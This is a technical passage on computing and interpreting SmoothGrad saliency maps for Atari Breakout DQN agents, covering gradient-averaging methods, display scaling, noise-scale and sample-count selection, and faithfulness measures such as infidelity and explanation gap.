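As in the ripple example, fluctuations cancel only in the first version, which keeps the signs until after the averaging. If a pixel's gradient is pure Gaussian noise with mean zero and spread s, its signed average approaches 0 as n grows. But the average of its absolute values approaches

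2 · ∫₀^∞ g · p(g) dg = s · √(2/π) ≈ 0.80s

where p is the Gaussian density. More copies only bring the result closer to 0.80s, so this version cannot remove the noise however many copies we use.

This can even reverse the order of two pixels. Suppose an empty background pixel has gradients with mean 0 and spread 2, and a ball pixel has gradients with mean 1 and spread 0.5:

| Averaging method | Background pixel | Ball pixel |
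|---|---|---|
| Absolute value of the mean | 0 | 1.00 |
| Mean of absolute values | 1.60 | 1.01 |
| Mean of squares | 4.00 | 1.25 |
| Variance (VarGrad) | 4.00 | 0.25 |

These are the values for unlimited copies. With 50 copies, the background pixel in the signed version would typically have a value of about 0.23, still well below the ball's. In the other three versions, the background is brighter than the ball.

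In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) make the same distinction on theoretical grounds, arguing that the average of absolute values, unlike the signed average, is not the gradient of any smoothed model. They also describe VarGrad as an estimate of a smoothed model's gradient, which cannot be right because a variance discards the mean gradient.

Still, fluctuations in the gradient can carry information. If the Q-value is highest at a pixel's present brightness and falls when the pixel gets brighter or darker, the signed gradients cancel even though the pixel matters, while their squares and variance remain positive. Averages of squared gradients have also done well in tests that retrain image classifiers without the highest-scored pixels. The mean of squares equals the variance plus the square of the mean, so it combines steady and unstable effects. It also exaggerates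 contrast, since a gradient twice as large becomes four times as bright, but taking the square root before display corrects this.

VarGrad shows where the gradient is unstable by measuring its variance across the noisy copies. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) cites Seo and colleagues' theoretical finding that VarGrad is independent of the gradient and captures higher-order derivatives. In a ReLU network, the variance comes from copies landing in different linear regions. If all the copies land in one region, VarGrad is zero everywhere, even at a pixel that strongly affects the Q-value. It can therefore complement a SmoothGrad map but not replace it.

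Software often averages the absolute values or squares of gradients without making this obvious. Captum's function for raw gradient maps returns absolute values by default, so passing it to the library's smoothing function gives the mean of absolute values. Setting `abs=False` keeps the signs. With the same default, Captum's VarGrad option computes the variance of the absolute gradients. The saliency library from PAIR, a research group at Google, has a `magnitude` option that is on by default. In the code reproduced in Snyk's *How to use the saliency.base.SaliencyMask function in saliency*, this option squares each gradient before averaging. MONAI has the same default.

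Papers also differ in whether and where they take the absolute value, so a reader cannot tell from the name "SmoothGrad" alone which map was computed. Smilkov and colleagues' formula averages the signed gradients, but Sarpong and Commey's definition puts an absolute value inside the average. Beylier and colleagues averaged over 20 copies at σ = 0.1 and took the absolute value afterwards.

### Turning the average into an image

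The average contains a separate map for each of the four frames. Showing them side by side keeps all the information. Adding the signed maps shows the effect of changing a pixel in all four frames at once, which is useful for static objects but can hide the agent's use of motion. For example, if a pixel scores 0.8 in the newest frame and −0.8 in the oldest, the agent responds to a change between them, but the sum is zero.

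Rosynski and colleagues ran into this problem with guided backpropagation. In their Breakout agent's maps for earlier frames, gradients were positive at the ball's position in each frame and negative around its current position. Positive and negative gradients would cancel if the frames were added, so most of their maps show only the newest frame. This keeps the maps simple but hides any reliance on the older frames. Adding absolute values avoids the cancellation and shows where the agent is sensitive in any frame, but not how it compares the frames.

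The next choice is whether to show the sign of each score or only its absolute value. Smilkov and colleagues found absolute values clearer for photographs, where an object may be lighter or darker than its background. For handwritten digits, which are always white on black, they thought the sign was informative. Breakout is more like the digits, because the ball is always brighter than the empty background. With the difference target, a positive score at the ball means that brightening those pixels favours the chosen action, so a map with separate colours for positive and negative scores is worth showing.

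"SmoothGrad: removing noise by adding noise" recommends capping the brightest values at about the 99th percentile, since a few extreme pixels can leave the rest of the map almost black. In an 84×84 frame, the top 1% is about 70 pixels, which may include the whole ball and much of the paddle. Capping would then make the ball and that part of the paddle equally bright, even if one matters far more than the other. It is best to cap only the displayed map and use the original scores for any test.

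Some methods multiply the map by the input image, which tends to make the map look sharper. Smilkov and colleagues warn that pixels with a value of zero can then never appear in the map. In Breakout, the multiplication would erase the entire black background, including any gap in the wall that the agent was aiming for, so the map would look clean whatever the agent had learned.

Finally, the scores must be converted to brightness. Dividing each frame's map by its own maximum makes every map easy to see, but hides changes in strength between frames. If the highest score is 5 in one frame and 0.05 in the next, both appear at full brightness. With one scale for the whole video, the second frame's map is almost black.

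For guided backpropagation, Rosynski and colleagues found that scaling each frame separately made the highlights flash more strongly, while using one scale for the whole video gave smoother transitions. They found the single scale best for comparing the value and advantage streams, and thought it revealed states the agent had rarely visited, where the gradients were weaker. Weak gradients can have other causes, such as a saturated output, so a dark frame alone does not show that the state was unfamiliar.

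A single scale for the whole video is therefore the better default, though a dark frame can be scaled separately for closer inspection. A single scale requires computing all the maps before displaying any, and one extreme frame can darken the rest unless the cap covers the whole video. Comparing two targets by brightness also requires the same scale for both. Some flicker will remain because fresh noise at every decision gives each map a different sampling error. Reusing the same n noise patterns throughout the video reduces this flicker, but the remaining error may stay in place and look like a stable feature.

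### Computing cost

A raw gradient map takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. SmoothGrad takes one of each for every one of its n noisy copies of the frame stack, plus one forward pass on the clean stack to find the chosen action. With 50 copies and an agent that makes 15 decisions per second, mapping every decision in one minute of play takes 45,900 forward and 45,000 backward passes.

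The copies do not depend on each other, so a graphics processor can process many at once. Fifty Breakout frame stacks take about 5.6 megabytes as 32-bit numbers, though the network's intermediate results need additional memory. For larger inputs, Captum has a setting that limits how many copies it processes together, which saves memory without changing the total number of passes.

Mapping the difference between Q-values takes no more computation than mapping a single Q-value, because the difference is also one number. Separate maps for all four actions can share the forward passes but need four times as many backward passes. Subtracting the signed average gradients for these actions then gives the map of any difference between them, with no further passes. The four ways of averaging also need no extra passes if the code keeps running sums of the gradients, their absolute values and their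 squares.

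## Choosing the noise scale and the number of samples

A SmoothGrad map describes a smoothed version of the agent. The noise scale σ sets the amount of smoothing, and a larger sample count n makes the map a more precise description of that smoothed agent. The usual values for both come from experiments on photographs. On Atari frames, the same σ can add enough noise that the agent no longer plays the game, so σ is worth checking on each agent before trusting a map.

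### Where the usual values come from

Smilkov and colleagues compared noise scales on five photographs of gazelles, using the image classifier Inception v3 and averaging over 50 noisy copies per map. They judged by eye that a σ of 10–20% of the value range removed much of the grain while keeping the structure of the image. They made a similar comparison on five handwritten digits, with 100 copies per map. In their view, the ideal σ depends on the input.

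To test the sample count, Smilkov and colleagues (2017) fixed σ at 10% and increased n. The maps grew smoother, but they saw little further change beyond 50 copies. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024) found much the same in *Rethinking the Principle of Gradient Smooth Methods in Model Explanation*, which introduced AdaptGrad. With σ at 20%, a different classifier's map for a photograph of a dog settled at around 50 to 70 copies.

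Bacha and George (2025) chose similar values in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, where they used SmoothGrad to show which parts of a training image had influenced a classifier's prediction on a test image. They drew a grid of maps for one pair of images, with five values of σ from 0 to 50% and four sample counts from 1 to 100. Based on this grid and the 2017 advice, they chose a σ of 5–20% and about 50 samples. They also noticed that a larger network was slightly less sensitive to noise than a smaller one, so the best σ may depend on the network as well as the image.

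Bacha and George tested their maps numerically at one setting, with σ at 5% and 30 copies. They kept only the highest-scored pixels of a training image and trained the network for one more step on that masked image. When they kept between 10% and 60% of the pixels, the extra step improved the prediction on the test image more than it did with the same number of random pixels. So the maps carried information at that setting, but the test did not compare different values of σ.

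The usual range for the noise scale σ comes from people looking at saliency maps for photographs and digits. The σ that Beylier and colleagues used on Atari agents is within that range.

### How the noise compares with a small ball

As calculated earlier, noise moves the Breakout agent's frame stack a distance of about 168σ, which is about 25 at σ = 0.15. If the ball covers four pixels in each frame and is 0.6 brighter than the background, erasing it from all four frames changes 16 values by 0.6 each, a distance of √16 × 0.6 = 2.4. The noise therefore moves the input about ten times as far as erasing the ball does.

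The same comparison works for any object. If an object covers a share p of the input values and differs from its background by c, erasing it moves the input as far as noise with

σ = c · √p

For the ball, p is 16/28,224, and the σ at which noise amounts to erasing it is 0.014, or less than 4 of the 255 grey levels. For an animal that fills a quarter of a photograph and differs from its background by 0.3, the equivalent σ is 0.15, in the middle of the recommended range. In the game, noise with that σ amounts to erasing about ten balls.

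Distance alone exaggerates the damage, however. The noise spreads over all 28,224 values, and very little of it happens to point in the direction that erases the ball. Along that direction its standard deviation is only 0.15, a sixteenth of the 2.4 needed. A detector that added up the right 16 values would find the ball without difficulty. But a network that reacts to single bright pixels would also react to specks of noise, and their number rises steeply with σ:

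| σ | Standard deviation in grey levels | Distance moved | Distance relative to erasing the ball | Background specks per frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.6 | 1.7 | 0.7 | 0 |
| 0.02 | 5.1 | 3.4 | 1.4 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 13 | 8.4 | 3.5 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 26 | 17 | 7 | 10 |
| 0.15 | 38 | 25 | 10.5 | 160 |
| 0.20 | 51 | 34 | 14 | 470 |

The last column counts the pixels that the noise would raise to at least half the ball's brightness if the whole frame were black. There are almost none up to σ = 0.05, but about 160 at σ = 0.15, so the ball appears among many fainter dots.

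Whether an agent can still pick out the ball in a noisy frame depends on what it learned, and its training probably gave it no reason to learn this. *Snooping Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out that Atari frames lack the noise, occlusion and lighting changes found in natural images, which raises the risk that an agent overfits to clean frames. Unlike a classifier trained on photographs, which has already been exposed to grain and shadows, an agent trained on Breakout has processed the same black background millions of times.

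### Samples outside the range of pixel values

Zhou, Wang and colleagues measured how often noise pushes pixels outside the valid range on 1,000 photographs, with σ at 20% and 50 copies of each. Every photograph produced some out-of-range values, as expected with so many pixels and copies. Overall, 12.62% of pixel values fell outside the range. The expected share would be 16% if every brightness were equally common.

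They call this share "inherent noise" and argue that it causes the grain that remains in a SmoothGrad map however many copies go into the average. Their remedy, AdaptGrad, gives each pixel its own noise scale:

σᵢ = min(xᵢ − x_min, x_max − xᵢ) / (√2 · erfinv((1 + c)/2))

Here xᵢ is the pixel's value, x_min and x_max are the ends of the range, erfinv is the inverse of the error function, and c is a confidence level, set to 0.95. The numerator is the distance to the nearer end of the range, and the denominator is about 2.24 when c = 0.95. A mid-grey pixel gets a σ of 0.5/2.24 = 0.22, and a pixel near either end gets very little noise. For evenly spread brightness values, the expected share of values that fall out of range drops from 16% to 1.4%.

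On photographs, AdaptGrad's maps looked cleaner and scored slightly higher on sparseness, which measures how strongly a map concentrates on a few pixels. For one classifier, the raw gradient scored 0.542, SmoothGrad 0.533 and AdaptGrad 0.561. Zhou, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that such measures are only indirect tests of an explanation. The improvement might also come from adding less noise overall, because AdaptGrad's average σ is about 0.11 for evenly spread brightness values, compared with the 0.2 they use for SmoothGrad. Comparing AdaptGrad with SmoothGrad at σ = 0.11 would help test this.

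In Breakout, a black pixel lies at the end of the range, so its σᵢ is zero and AdaptGrad adds no noise to it. Only the bricks, walls, paddle, ball and score vary between copies. This removes the specks from the background, but it also means the average includes no frames where something appears in empty space. The amount of blurring also depends on each object's brightness. A ball at 0.6 gets a σ of 0.18 and a brick at 0.2 gets 0.09, so their scores are not strictly comparable.

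Clipping has a different drawback, the brightening of the black background mentioned earlier. Because it removes only the negative half of the noise, a black pixel's average brightness becomes

∫₀^∞ ε · p(ε) dε = σ/√(2π) ≈ 0.4σ

where p is the Gaussian density. At σ = 0.15 this is 0.06, or about 15 of the 255 grey levels, across the entire background.

A uniform increase in brightness can affect the network more than random noise of the same size. The first layer of the standard Atari network applies filters that cover 8×8 pixels in all four frames, or 256 values. Without clipping, the noise in the average of 256 black values mostly cancels, leaving a standard deviation of 0.15/16, or about 0.009. With clipping, that average rises by 0.06 in every noisy copy. For a filter that responds to overall brightness, this shift is more than six times as large as the unclipped fluctuation, and taking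 more copies does not remove it. A filter whose weights add up to zero, such as an edge detector, would not respond to the uniform increase.

For a mostly black game, the negative brightness values left by not clipping seem less harmful than the haze that clipping adds, especially if σ is small. At σ = 0.02, clipping would brighten black pixels by only 2 grey levels on average, so the choice hardly matters.

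### How Atari agents play on noisy frames

The arithmetic shows how unusual the noisy frames are, but an agent has to be tested on them to find out whether it can still play well. Several groups have run such tests, mostly to study robustness, and their results differ greatly between games.

Such, Madhavan and colleagues (*An Atari Model Zoo*, 2018) added increasingly strong Gaussian noise to the frames shown to agents trained with seven algorithms, on 13 games that did not include Breakout. Agents trained with algorithms that search directly for a policy lost a smaller share of their score than those trained with algorithms that learn Q-values, such as DQN. But the Q-value agents started with better scores, which makes the comparison hard to interpret.

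In *CROP*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2021) ran the most relevant experiments for SmoothGrad. They wanted to guarantee that small disturbances could not change an agent's action, so they averaged each Q-value over many noisy copies of the frame and had the agent take the action with the highest average. Those averages are values of the blurred function f_σ, whose gradient SmoothGrad estimates. The averaged agent's score therefore measures how well the agent that a SmoothGrad map describes can play.

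On Freeway, they tested σ up to 1.0, the whole brightness range, and found that agents could tolerate large noise. On Pong, which also has a small ball, they recommend a σ of 0.01–0.03 for almost all the agents. That recommendation reflects both the score and the strength of the guarantee, not just tolerance. Still, even the low end of the usual SmoothGrad range of 0.1–0.2 is more than three times the top of the range recommended for Pong.

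The Freeway result also needs some caution. A decent score there does not prove that the agent can still see the cars, because a player who only walks up the screen will sometimes cross the road and score points.

*Breaking the Barrier* (Sun, Gao and Weng, 2024) measured the loss in score across Pong, Freeway and RoadRunner combined, with the average score of an ordinary DQN on clean frames set to 1. When the same DQN chose its actions by combining its outputs over noisy copies of each frame, the score fell to 0.424. Three DQNs trained to withstand small adversarial changes did worse, scoring between 0.253 and 0.345. Their resistance to such changes evidently does not extend to Gaussian noise over the whole screen.

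They then trained a denoiser, a network that tries to restore the clean frame, and placed it in front of the ordinary DQN. The score rose to 0.989. The noisy frames therefore still contained most of the information needed to play, and the DQN had failed because it could not use them, much as the calculation for the ball would suggest. However, a saliency map of the DQN with the denoiser would not explain the original DQN, because adding the denoiser makes it a different agent.

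*Dynamic Bottleneck for Robust Self-Supervised Exploration* (2021) compared agents that explored Atari games with and without pixel noise, and its result for Breakout is discouraging. The noise did little harm in most games, and the main method did slightly better with it in two of them. Breakout was the exception, which the paper attributes to the ball being too small to distinguish from the noise.

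This makes a σ of 0.1–0.2 a doubtful default for games in which a few pixels determine the action. A starting value near the 0.01–0.03 range for Pong is more sensible, though none of this establishes a safe σ for a Breakout DQN.

### A check for the noise scale

The suggested check below combines these kinds of measurement and is not an established standard test. It needs a few hundred frame stacks recorded from clean games, covering different situations.

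1. Choose values of σ that start at 0 and rise slowly, for example 0, 0.005, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.1, 0.15 and 0.2.
2. At each σ, add noise to every recorded stack and count how often the agent picks the same action as on the clean stack.
3. Let the agent play whole games on noisy frames and record its score.
4. Compute each map twice with different random seeds and record how closely the two agree.
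5. Reject every σ at which the agent no longer plays its game.

The noise must be the same as that used to compute the map, with the same choices about clipping and about separate or shared noise for the four frames.

The same-action rate takes little compute because it needs only forward passes, but it has to be compared with chance. Suppose the agent does nothing on 70% of clean frames and takes each of the other three actions on 10%. If noise made its choices unrelated to the frame but kept these proportions, they would still match its clean choices 0.7² + 3 × 0.1² = 52% of the time, so an agreement of 60% would be poor.

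Some disagreements are harmless. When the ball is far from the paddle, for example, several actions may be almost equally good, so it matters little if noise changes the agent's choice. To account for this, we can also record the loss in Q-value, which is the best action's Q-value minus that of the action chosen under noise, both computed on the clean frame. Low agreement with a tiny average loss is less worrying than high agreement with occasional large losses.

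It also helps to look at different game situations separately. On Pong, Wu and colleagues found that the size of the disturbance they could guarantee against rose and fell periodically during play. They give the ball flying towards the paddle as an example of a more stable moment. In Breakout, an average over all frames could hide that the agent fails just as it has to catch the ball.

Whole games are necessary because errors accumulate. At 15 decisions per second, 95% agreement still means about 45 changed actions per minute, and one of them may lose the ball. If the agent acts on a single noisy copy of the input at each step, its score shows whether it can cope with the individual inputs at which SmoothGrad takes gradients. If it acts on Q-values averaged over many noisy copies, as in Wu and colleagues' experiments, the score shows whether the averaged agent can play. This second score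 may be higher, because averaging can cancel mistakes that differ between copies. If even the averaged agent plays badly, its map is an explanation of a bad player and provides little information about the original agent.

The acceptable drop in score is a matter of judgement. A cautious rule is to reject a σ once the noisy scores fall clearly outside the normal variation of clean games. It also helps to compare the noisy scores with the score of a player that ignores the screen and repeats one action, which would expose the problem with Freeway. If a Breakout agent plays normally up to σ = 0.03 and loses half its score at 0.05, the upper limit is 0.03, even if the map still looks grainy there.

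Of the remaining σ values, the smallest that gives a readable map stays closest to the original agent. Showing the maps for neighbouring values beside it lets readers see whether the highlights persist. A spot that appears at σ = 0.02 but not at 0.01 or 0.03 is weak evidence about the agent. If no acceptable σ gives a readable map, SmoothGrad is unsuitable for that agent.

A further check on each frame takes almost no extra computation. The code already calculates all the Q-values for every noisy copy, so it can count the copies in which the chosen action still has the highest Q-value. If the agent moved left on the clean frame but left has the highest Q-value in only 12 of 50 copies, most of the gradients in the average come from frames on which the agent would have acted differently. This count is worth printing under the map.

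### Choosing the number of samples

Once σ is fixed, choosing n is mainly a tradeoff between compute and sampling error, which shrinks as 1/√n. Going from 50 to 100 copies reduces the error by only 29%, which explains why viewers see little change beyond 50. But small objects in a game need more precision per pixel than large objects in photographs. When a viewer looks at a gazelle, the eye blends thousands of neighbouring pixels and much of their error cancels, whereas the ball's score depends on only about four pixels per frame.

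The two maps from step 4 give an estimate of how many copies are enough. Let r be the correlation between the signed scores of two maps that each average n copies. If the sampling errors are independent of each other and unrelated to the underlying map, reaching a higher correlation r′ takes about

n′ = n · r′(1 − r) / (r(1 − r′))

copies. For example, if two maps with 50 copies each have a correlation of 0.8, a correlation of 0.95 would take 50 × (0.95 × 0.2)/(0.8 × 0.05) = 238 copies. Each map resembles the map for unlimited copies more closely than it resembles the other, since both contain errors. That correlation is about √r, or 0.89 in this case. There is no need to compute a second map from scratch, because splitting the copies of one map into two halves and comparing them gives r for half the sample count.

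The pixels with the largest gradients dominate a correlation over the whole frame, so it can be high while the ball's score is still unreliable. The running sums described earlier solve this because they give the variance v of the gradient at every pixel, and the standard error of a pixel's score over n noisy copies is √(v/n). If the gradients at a ball pixel have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 3, then 50 copies give a standard error of 0.42, which is a little under half the score. Reducing the error to 0.1 would take (3/0.1)² = 900 copies.

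Using that many copies is feasible for a single decision, but not for a long video. A practical compromise is to use 20 to 50 copies for the video and several hundred for the few frames that an argument depends on. The sweep over σ takes fewer backward passes than a video of two minutes of play at 50 copies per decision. It needs 80,000 for two maps of 50 copies for each of 100 frame stacks, at eight noise scales above zero.

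## What smoothing does to faithfulness

A map can be unfaithful even when σ is small enough for the agent to play its game. Published results seem to conflict, mostly because researchers have different ideas of what a map should be faithful to. Some found that SmoothGrad describes a network better than the raw gradient does, some found that it does worse, and others count any smoothing as a loss of faithfulness.

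### The gradient and the response

A map can be faithful to the gradient at the exact frame, which measures the effect of very small pixel changes. It can also be faithful to the agent's response to changes of a stated size, such as adding random noise with σ = 0.1 or removing the ball.

The raw gradient map shows exactly how the agent's output responds to very small changes in the input, so smoothing can't make it more faithful in that sense. The raw gradient is not necessarily exact for larger changes, and a smoothed map may predict the response to them better.

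A single ReLU unit that reads one pixel shows both effects:

f(x) = max(0, x − 0.5)

At a brightness of x = 0.3 the unit is off, so its output and its gradient are both 0. In the copies where the Gaussian noise exceeds 0.2, the unit turns on and its gradient is 1. The smoothed gradient is therefore the probability that the noise exceeds 0.2.

| Noise scale σ | Raw gradient | Smoothed gradient | Reduction in prediction error from smoothing |
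|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.02 | 9% |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.16 | 33% |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.31 | 45% |

The last column compares how well the two gradients predict the response to random changes in brightness with the same σ. The prediction is the gradient multiplied by the change in brightness, and the error is the average squared difference between the predicted and true changes in output. Smoothing reduces the error in every row, but more than half remains because no single slope can describe a function that is flat on one side and rises on the other.

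The smoothed score is useful if the pixel can become much brighter during play. Suppose a bright object moves over it and raises its brightness from 0.3 to 0.9. The output then rises by 0.4. The raw gradient predicts no change, and the smoothed gradient at σ = 0.4 predicts a rise of 0.6 × 0.31 = 0.19, which is too small but in the right direction.

The same score misleads a viewer who takes it to mean that the output currently depends on the pixel, because the output is the same for any brightness up to 0.5. It also misleads if the pixel belongs to a wall that never gets brighter than 0.3, because the network's response to a brighter wall doesn't affect how the agent plays. In a real network, where a unit combines many pixels, the noise can create a pattern that never occurs in the game and switches the unit on.

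The score also depends heavily on the noise scale σ. The same pixel of the same unit scores 0.02 at one σ and 0.31 at another, so a smoothed map is hard to interpret unless its caption gives σ.

### Predicting the response to larger changes

The earlier derivative-free formula for SmoothGrad gave each pixel's score as the slope of a straight line fitted to the network's outputs on the noisy copies. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues, 2021) proves that this also works when one linear model is fitted to all the inputs at once. The proof uses a version of LIME, a method that explains a network by fitting a simple model to its outputs on altered copies of the input. This version alters the copies with Gaussian noise and fits a linear model by least squares. With unlimited copies, the linear model's weights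 equal the SmoothGrad map.

SmoothGrad is therefore faithful in one precise sense, because no other linear map predicts the response to Gaussian noise of scale σ with a smaller average squared error. But this holds only for changes the size of that noise. If we use the slope of 0.31 from the last row of the table to predict the response to noise with σ = 0.1, the error is 15 times that of the raw gradient.

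The best linear fit may also be poor. To check this for an agent, we can compute the map from half of the noisy copies and use it to predict the Q-values for the other half. For each copy, the predicted change in the Q-value is the sum over all pixels of the signed score times the noise. The check takes no further passes through the network. If the predictions explain little of the variation in the Q-value, either the map still has a large sampling error, which more copies would reduce, or the agent's response is far from linear, which more copies would not change.

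Agarwal and colleagues tested the equivalence on tabular data, using small networks with ten units in each hidden layer. They used a simulated dataset with two features, a company finance dataset with 15 and an online shopping dataset with 11. SmoothGrad and the linear fit gave nearly the same explanations after about 100 noisy copies. Without further assumptions, the linear fit for a Breakout frame stack would need at least 28,224 copies, one for each weight it estimates. SmoothGrad has no such minimum, because every gradient contains a value for each pixel.

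They also derived a limit on how fast a smoothed map can change between nearby inputs. If the gradient's length never exceeds G, the limit is G/(2σ) per unit of distance, so doubling σ halves it. This limit is too low, as f(x) = |x| shows. Its slope is always −1 or 1, but near zero its smoothed slope changes at a rate of about 0.80/σ, above the stated limit of 0.50/σ. A limit of G/σ holds. It covers a DQN, unlike the limit that Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues proved, because a ReLU network's gradient is bounded even though its Q-values are not.

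### Infidelity and sensitivity

Noise over the whole screen is only one kind of change. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, defined a measure that works for any distribution of changes. If Φ is the map and I is a random change subtracted from the input, then

infidelity = E[(I·Φ − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²]

The map's predicted change in output is I·Φ, the sum of each pixel's score multiplied by its change. The actual change is f(x) − f(x − I). Infidelity is the average squared difference between the two, so lower is better.

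Which map has the lowest infidelity depends on the choice of I. If I is a tiny change to one pixel at a time, the best map approaches the raw gradient. If I is zero-mean Gaussian noise with scale σ, the best map is the SmoothGrad map, as in the linear fit. A ranking of maps by infidelity is therefore meaningful only when the choice of I is reported with it.

Their other measure, max-sensitivity, is the largest change in the map when the input moves by at most a small distance r:

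sensitivity = max ‖Φ(y) − Φ(x)‖ over all inputs y with ‖y − x‖ ≤ r

Low sensitivity alone does little to show that a map is faithful, because a map that is the same for every input has zero sensitivity but provides no information about the network.

Smoothing can reduce both sensitivity and infidelity, even though it discards detail. Yeh and colleagues give an example, a function of two inputs a and b that rises alternately with one and then the other. At a = 20 and b = 11.9, its value is 16 and its gradient is (1, 0), which suggests that b has no effect. But raising b to 15.9 raises the output to 18. With very wide smoothing, the gradient is about (0.5, 0.5), which correctly predicts a rise of 4 × 0.5 = 2. The smoothed gradient also stays nearly the same from one input to the next, so its sensitivity is lower too.

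They then proved a general result:

infidelity of the smoothed map ≤ C₂/(1 − 2√C₁) × average infidelity of the original maps around x

C₁ is small if the network responds to I similarly at x and at the noisy copies, but the copies' maps predict that response badly. C₂ is at most 1, and it is small if the copies' prediction errors largely cancel. Smoothing therefore helps when the gradient fluctuates much more than the response, as in the ripple example.

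The theorem requires C₁ to be at most 1/√2 (about 0.71), but its formula makes sense only if C₁ is below 0.25. At C₁ = 0.5, for example, the right-hand side is negative, which is impossible for an average of squares. Even when C₁ is below 0.25, the theorem guarantees an improvement on the average only if C₂ is smaller than 1 − 2√C₁, which is 0.6 at C₁ = 0.04. The theorem shows how smoothing could help, but nobody has reported these two quantities for a game-playing agent, so it can't be used to determine whether smoothing does help.

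Yeh and colleagues measured how smoothing affects faithfulness in image classifiers, averaging their results over 50 images. They smoothed each map by averaging the maps for 200 copies of the image, each with uniform noise between -0.2 and 0.2 added. For handwritten digits, they tested the maps alone by replacing the whole image with a noisy black one. In the other tests, they multiplied the maps by the image and removed square patches.

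| Test | Sensitivity, raw → smoothed | Infidelity, raw → smoothed | Infidelity of the map optimised for the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, map alone | 0.86 → 0.23 | 4.12 → 1.84 | 0.51 |
| Digits, map × image | 0.56 → 0.28 | 2.38 → 1.89 | 0.46 |
| CIFAR10, map × image | 1.15 → 1.15 | 15.99 → 13.94 | 2.27 |
| ImageNet, map × image | 1.16 → 0.59 | 0.25 → 0.24 | 0.04 |

Infidelity fell by 55% in the first row but by only 4% on ImageNet, which has the most complex images in the table. Sensitivity did not change on CIFAR10, although Yeh and colleagues state that smoothing improved both measures for every method and dataset. Before measuring infidelity, they rescaled each map to fit the responses as well as possible, so the results concern the pattern of scores and not their absolute size.

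As the noise radius increased from 0.1 to 2.0 on the digits, sensitivity kept falling, but infidelity fell at first and then gradually rose. A map may therefore become less faithful as σ grows, even while it becomes steadier.

They also tested whether lower infidelity helps people. They trained two classifiers on pictures that combined a photograph of a bird or a frog with a caption, one to rely on the photograph and the other on the caption. Sixteen people looked at maps and guessed which part the classifier had used. The guesses were right 47% of the time with raw gradient maps and 50% with SmoothGrad, no better than chance, but 88% with the map optimised for infidelity.

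SmoothGrad reduced infidelity from 0.55 to 0.38 in this experiment. If each person judged both classifiers with each kind of map, the difference between 47% and 50% is one answer out of 32. So the maps became measurably more faithful, but this did not help these viewers answer the kind of question we usually ask about an agent, which is whether it uses the ball or something else.

### The distance from the raw gradient

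Mehrpanah and colleagues treat smoothing as a cost. In their work on the complexity-faithfulness trade-off, they regard SmoothGrad as an explanation of a substitute network f̃ instead of the original f, and define the explanation gap between them as

gap = ∫ ‖∇f(x) − ∇f̃(x)‖² dx

where the integral runs over the data. The raw gradient has a gap of zero by definition, and no smoothed map can do better.

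In terms of waves, the gap is proportional to

∫ ω² · |f̂(ω) − f̃̂(ω)|² dω

where ω is frequency and f̂(ω) and f̃̂(ω) are the strengths of that frequency in the two functions. The factor ω² means that removing a fast wave widens the gap much more than removing a slow wave of the same height. For SmoothGrad, the substitute is the blurred function f_σ, and a larger σ damps every wave more strongly. The gap therefore never shrinks as σ grows.

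The ripple function 2x + 0.1 · sin(50x) shows how this fits with the results on infidelity. The mean squared gap between its raw and smoothed slopes is 0.17 at σ = 0.01 and 12.5 at σ = 0.1, where smoothing removes almost all of the ripple's slope. The second gap is nearly the largest possible, but the same smoothing gives a better prediction of how the function responds to random changes with σ = 0.1 from x = 0. The raw slope of 7 has a mean squared error of 0.255, while the smoothed slope of 2 has an error of 0.005, about 50 times smaller.

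Mehrpanah and colleagues used the change in a map's expected frequency as a proxy for the gap, which they did not measure directly because many methods never compute their substitute network. Expected frequency is a map's average spatial frequency, and it is high for grainy maps. They averaged the results over 1,000 images and multiplied them by 10,000.

| Classifier | Raw gradient | SmoothGrad | Reported change |
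|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network with ReLUs | 0.390 | 0.286 | 0.104 |
| The same design with rounded ReLUs | 0.202 | 0.196 | 0.005 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.263 | 0.247 | 0.017 |
| Vision transformer | 0.222 | 0.221 | 0.001 |

Of the six alternatives to the raw gradient, SmoothGrad caused the largest change on the ReLU network, but it changed almost nothing on the rounded network and the vision transformer. Yeh and colleagues saw a similar pattern on digits, where smoothing reduced infidelity from 2.42 to 1.88 for an ordinary network but only from 0.36 to 0.35 for one trained to resist adversarial changes. The effect of SmoothGrad evidently depends on how sharply the network's gradient changes. Atari networks usually have ordinary ReLUs and aren't trained to resist adversarial changes, so smoothing should change their maps noticeably.

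Expected frequency is a weak measure of faithfulness, however. Shifting a map sideways leaves it unchanged, which Mehrpanah and colleagues count as an advantage. But if we shifted the bright spot from the ball to an empty part of the screen, the map would be wrong and its expected frequency would stay the same. A small change in expected frequency therefore does not show that two maps highlight the same objects.

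For SmoothGrad we can subtract the raw map from the averaged map, square the differences and add them up, so we don't need this substitute measure. Sampling error adds about v/n, the square of the standard error given earlier, to the sum for each pixel. The sum measures how far smoothing has moved an agent's map from the gradient, but not whether smoothing made the map better at predicting larger changes.

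### When smoothing gains nothing

Smoothing can make a map less faithful to the gradient without making it steadier. In *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations*, Tadesse, Hüyük and colleagues (2024) varied SmoothGrad's noise scale on a range of simple functions with three inputs, and found this for some of them. They measured faithfulness as the squared distance from the raw gradient, and robustness as the average squared difference between the maps of different inputs.

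We can work out the reason for their results with one input:

| Function | Raw gradient | Smoothed gradient | Effect of a larger σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| sin(x) | cos(x) | cos(x) · exp(−σ²/2) | less faithful, more robust |
| x³ | 3x² | 3x² + 3σ² | less faithful, equally robust |
| eˣ | eˣ | eˣ · exp(σ²/2) | less faithful, less robust |

For the cubic, smoothing adds the same amount to the score at every input, so the differences between scores stay the same. For the exponential, smoothing multiplies every score by a number greater than 1 (1.65 at σ = 1), so the differences grow too.

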